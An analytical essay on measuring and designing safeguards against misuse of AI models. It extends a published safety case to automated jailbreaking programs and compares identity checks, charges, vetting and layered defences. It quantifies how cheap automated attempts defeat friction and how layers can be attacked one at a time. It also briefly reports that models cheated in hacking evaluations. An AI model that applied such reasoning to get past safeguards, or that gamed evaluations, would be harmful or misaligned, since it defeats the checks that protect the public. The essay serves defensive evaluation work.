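*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete method for an AI model's own safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm.

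The developer first has experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers from the guarded model, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds to their recorded time instead of banning them. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to work out how much time to add.

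The resulting curve, E(r), gives the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. If a novice could make Q useful requests a day to an unguarded model, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days.

The developer then estimates how many people would persist for that long. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance that someone who spends time t will succeed, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The expected damage per year is:

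R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for the guarded model and for a world without the model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. If this added risk is above a limit chosen in advance, the developer doesn't release the model. After release, testers keep looking for new jailbreaks, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access if the estimated risk approaches the limit.

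This is a big improvement on reporting that testers needed 50 hours, because it shows why 50 hours should matter. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the same reason for the work, that developers need measurements on which they can set limits. But the method relies on human impatience. It assumes that safeguards deter people by taking up their time, that the number of attempts a year is fixed, and that nobody benefits from more than a certain number of requests a day.

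### The same case with a tireless attacker

Suppose 100 people a year begin a harmful project, and the share still working on it after t days is e^(−t/60). With an AI model, the project takes 100 days, using one answer from the model each day. Without one, it takes 400 days. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and a success does $100 million of damage. Getting past the model's safeguards adds 200 days if a person does it, or five days of the person's time if a program does it.

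| Situation | Days a person must spend | People who persist, out of 100 | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 400 | 0.1 | $1.3 million |
| Unguarded model | 100 | 19 | $189 million |
| Guarded model, person looks for jailbreaks | 300 | 0.7 | $6.7 million |
| Guarded model, program looks for jailbreaks | 105 | 17 | $174 million |

In this invented example, the same safeguards prevent 96% of the unguarded model's damage when a person has to defeat them, but only 8% when a program does the work. The numbers assume that the program eventually succeeds and that the attacker can afford to run it. Agents could also make things worse in ways the numbers leave out, by encouraging more people to start and by doing part of the project itself. If an agent halved the remaining 100 days of work, about 40 people would persist and the expected damage would be $400 million.

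Faster attackers would also leave developers less time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards and found that the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices needed a long time to use what they had gained. A developer who reacted within one month would be quick enough. If agents made every part of the project ten times faster, the three months would shrink to about nine days, and a one-month reaction would be far too slow.

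Laboratory work won't speed up like that, so the original argument is still fairly good for biological weapons. It is much weaker for hacking, where the agent can do nearly everything. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or happen quickly.

The method needs little repair. Its rules already let testers use other AI models and a cash budget, as a real novice could. At the five cents a try assumed earlier, $30,000 buys 600,000 tries, which would take a person about 25 years of full-time work at five minutes each. But the unit has to change, and developers should measure separately how much human time, money and calendar time it takes to defeat a safeguard.

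They should also publish results for several budgets. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded on 5% of tasks against Fable 5, spending up to about $20 a task. If each $20 attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding on any task, spending $2,000 per task would raise the success rate to 99%. If the 5% were the easiest tasks, spending more would hardly help the attacker. Testing with $20, $200 and $2,000 a task would show which is closer to the truth.

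Official guidance has not been updated for automated attackers. AISI published its principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025, and its list of red-team research showed no new version by late November 2026, although it had built its own automated jailbreaker by then. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was still for the filters to withstand several days of attack by experts.

Automated testers need supervision too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. At RAND, one agent saved time by building on the progress an earlier agent had left behind. A developer should therefore reset the system between attempts and check claimed successes. It should also still employ people, who may think of attacks that a program misses.

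### Making something other than time scarce

When better tests show that a safeguard is weak, someone has to replace it. The most promising replacements require something an attacker can't get by running an agent for longer.

| Safeguard | What the attacker needs | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | More people's identities | Less privacy, and no access for people without documents | Stolen or rented identities |
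| Payment or deposit | Money | Hardest on people with little money | Stolen cards and access keys |
| Physical presence | Someone who can turn up | Travel and delay | Hired helpers, or a remote option for people who can't come |
| Limited attempts | More tries | Lockouts after honest mistakes | Tries spread over many accounts, or deliberate lockouts |
| Vetted access | An approved account | Applications, monitoring and some unfair refusals | Stolen accounts, mistaken approvals and rival models |
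| Removing the weakness | A different weakness | New software or equipment, or less convenience | Old versions and insecure alternatives |

Identity checks work by making bans last. The prices of fake accounts suggest that these checks help only somewhat, since phone verification for a fake account cost less than $5 even under Japan's strict SIM card rules. A developer who wants to rely on identity checks should do as Clymer and colleagues suggest and pay testers to defeat them, then ask experts to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

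We can use the break-even formula to compare payments with physical presence. An unavoidable charge of φ per attempt raises the amount a success must earn by φ/s, where s is the success rate. The shop hacker succeeded in about 8% of attempts, so a $1 charge would add about $12 to the cost of a breach. A two-hour in-person visit, at $50 an hour, would add $1,250. In the search of smart contracts, only 0.07% of attempts succeeded, so even a $1 charge would add more than $1,400 to the cost of each success.

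Charges are therefore most effective against attackers who rely on very many attempts, each with little chance of success, and cheap agents are most useful for this kind of attack. But a business can impose charges only on people who must accept its terms. A bank can make customers visit a branch to open an account, and an AI developer can demand a deposit, but a shop can't bill a stranger for searching its website for flaws.

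Limits on attempts need no payment, and they stop a program as well as a person. But most websites count attempts separately for each account. If the ten most common passwords cover 2% of accounts, as in the leaked collection mentioned earlier, an attacker who tried all ten on every account of a website with a million accounts could get into 20,000 of them, even if the website allowed only ten guesses on each. Such a limit protects a customer well only if their password isn't one that an attacker would try first.

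### Access for approved users only

Anthropic uses vetting for its most capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations can apply through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. A criminal without an approved account can't get one by sending the model more requests. By default, approved users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. This is a drawback for a hospital or bank with confidential records, and Anthropic plans a system that would monitor the data on the customer's own computers instead.

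No public measurement shows how often vetting fails, but the risk must grow as more organisations join. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic then announced about 150 more, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. If each organisation independently had a 0.1% chance per year of letting a criminal use its account, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be about 18% with 200 organisations and more than 99% with 5,000. But keeping the group small leaves out the hospitals and small firms that most need help.

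Anthropic's partial answer is to let more people benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without talking to it freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into existing security tools. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users of such a tool get only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a patch, and that the tool rejects requests to carry out an attack. This makes a stolen account less useful, though a description of a flaw would still help a thief if the tool will examine other people's software.

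Vetting also has a weakness unrelated to the applicants. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use behind filters. Someone who completely jailbreaks Fable 5.2 gets the same capabilities without being vetted, so the hard barrier around Mythos 5.2 protects those capabilities only as well as the friction around Fable 5.2 does.

Other companies can also release a similar model to everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Vetting gives defenders a head start whose value depends on how many flaws they fix before it ends.

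### Removing the weakness

It is even better to write software without flaws for an attacker to find. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory. Some programming languages, such as Rust, automatically check for most of these errors, so programmers who use them can avoid most memory errors without having to find each one.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, using a safer programming language reduces the number of flaws. If a safer language had prevented 70 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example and each side found half of the rest, the attacker could use about seven or eight instead of 25. But rewriting old software is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. A safer language also doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to check whether a customer may see a file.

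*Passkeys* do something similar for passwords. A passkey is a secret stored on the user's device that proves who the user is without being sent to the website. The device also checks the website's address, so a fake copy of a bank's login page gets nothing a thief can use, however well written the phishing message is. The usual weakness is account recovery, because an attacker can pretend to be a user who has lost their device. A passkey also can't protect someone who has been persuaded to send the money themselves.

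Owners may have to disconnect equipment that they can't repair. However little an agent costs to run, it can't reach a pump that has no network connection. But engineers then have to travel to the pump to adjust it. Disconnection fails if people carry files in and out. Stuxnet reached computers that were not connected to the internet, probably on USB drives.

AI developers can try to remove a dangerous ability from a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a safety case based on what a model can't do from one based on safeguards around a capable model. If a model really lacks an ability, an attacker can't get it to use that ability by asking repeatedly. But Clymer and colleagues report that people can undo current methods of making a model forget, and that nobody knows how well leaving dangerous material out of the training data works. Knowledge of software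 flaws is especially hard to leave out, because programmers need it to avoid those flaws.

### The case for keeping friction

All these replacements take time and money, while friction is often cheap. Friction also stops people who are only mildly interested. Nearly everyone who got past the first question in Anthropic's challenge stopped before the end. Most people who are curious or briefly angry won't set up a program to keep trying for them. This protection lasts until someone else gives them a ready-made one. ARTEX did that for hacking, and Sperisen and colleagues think that anyone who can install Claude Code may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems.

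Friction can also give defenders time to respond, though this doesn't help a firm where nobody is watching for attacks. In the earlier race model, if defenders take two hours on average to stop an attack, making a three-hour attack take four hours reduces the attacker's chance of finishing first from 22% to 14%. But the friction has to add an hour of elapsed time. A bank that holds a payment overnight delays a program as much as a person, whereas a tedious form that would take a person an hour may take a program seconds.

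The most common argument for friction is that weak layers add up to a strong defence. An attacker who gets through each of three independent layers 10% of the time would get through all three only once in a thousand tries. That would discourage most people, but a program whose tries were independent would have an even chance of succeeding within 693.

The attacker could succeed much faster by attacking the layers one at a time. If it can see which layer stopped it and keep the progress it has made, it needs ten tries on average for each of the three layers, or 30 altogether instead of 1,000. Layers therefore multiply the number of tries needed only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, or at least doesn't reveal how far it got.

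Layers can also fail together. If there is a 5% chance that one event defeats all three, the attacker's chance of success on a single try rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. A stolen administrator account or a flaw in software that every layer uses could do this. Cheap labour could have the same effect on a puzzle, a slow registration form and an obscure web address, because all three depend on the attacker getting bored.

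A company that wants its layers of protection to fail separately should choose ones that demand different things from an attacker. Suppose a bank requires a passkey, holds large payments for a day and telephones customers about new recipients. A thief then has to control a device, go unnoticed for a day and deceive a person. An AI agent may help with the deception, but more agents don't defeat all three safeguards.
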